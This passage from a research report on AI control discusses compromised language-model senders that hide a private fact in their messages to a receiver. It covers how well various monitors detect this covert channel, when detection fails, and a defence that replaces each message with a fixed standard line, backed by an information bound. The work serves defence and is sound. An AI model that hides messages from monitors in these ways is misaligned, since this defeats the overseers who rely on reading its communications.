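General-purpose monitors did no better than chance against either compromised sender. The informed monitor did well against the first sender over 16 messages, but on single messages it ranked the two senders correctly only 64.5% of the time. A monitor that was also given the private fact detected both senders without error over 16 messages, which is another reason to test with invented supplier files.

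Pandey and colleagues also proved that, in the balanced case they analysed, the first sender is easier to detect when an honest sender's messages depend more on the private fact. A laboratory that trains its reader to be discreet would therefore make a compromised reader harder to detect.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because both senders depended on controlling the software that samples the model's responses. In a dual-LLM agent, that software belongs to the controller, which the laboratory trusts, so a reader that only writes an answer would have to achieve the same effect without that control. The ordering agent also grades the same suppliers many times. If a reader's choices always followed ownership, a monitor that knew the pattern could notice it within a few answers, but it would have no such clue if the leak were confined to one answer.

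*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that combines statistics about wording, timing and tool calls. Ghanem plans to test it against agents that keep changing the code they use for hidden messages. The figures published so far are placeholders for later measurements, so they are no evidence that the detector works.

#### Replacing the message with a fixed form

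Pandey and colleagues also tried removing hidden content without having to detect it. A program read the route from each message, discarded the rest and sent the receiver a standard line for that route. The receiver made the same decisions as before because it had only ever used the route. Recovery of the private fact from the first compromised sender's messages fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is no better than guessing.

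This is paraphrasing of the kind that does destroy information, since it turns every message about one route into the same line. It also comes with a guarantee. If the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for every route, and the sender names the wrong route in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, then

$$I \le 2\varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the standard line reveals about the fact beyond what the correct route reveals. With an error rate of 1.4%, that is at most 0.028 bits. The bound holds for any sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver. To leak more, the sender has to make more routing mistakes, and the laboratory can count those.

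The guarantee applies to one message at a time. If the fact stays the same over a hundred messages, as the ownership of a supplier would, the bounds add up to 2.8 bits and no longer protect a one-bit secret. To protect it, the laboratory would need a much lower error rate or far fewer messages.

It also requires a single correct answer, so it can cover prices and grades set by an exact rule, but not grades based on judgement, which have no clear mistakes to count.
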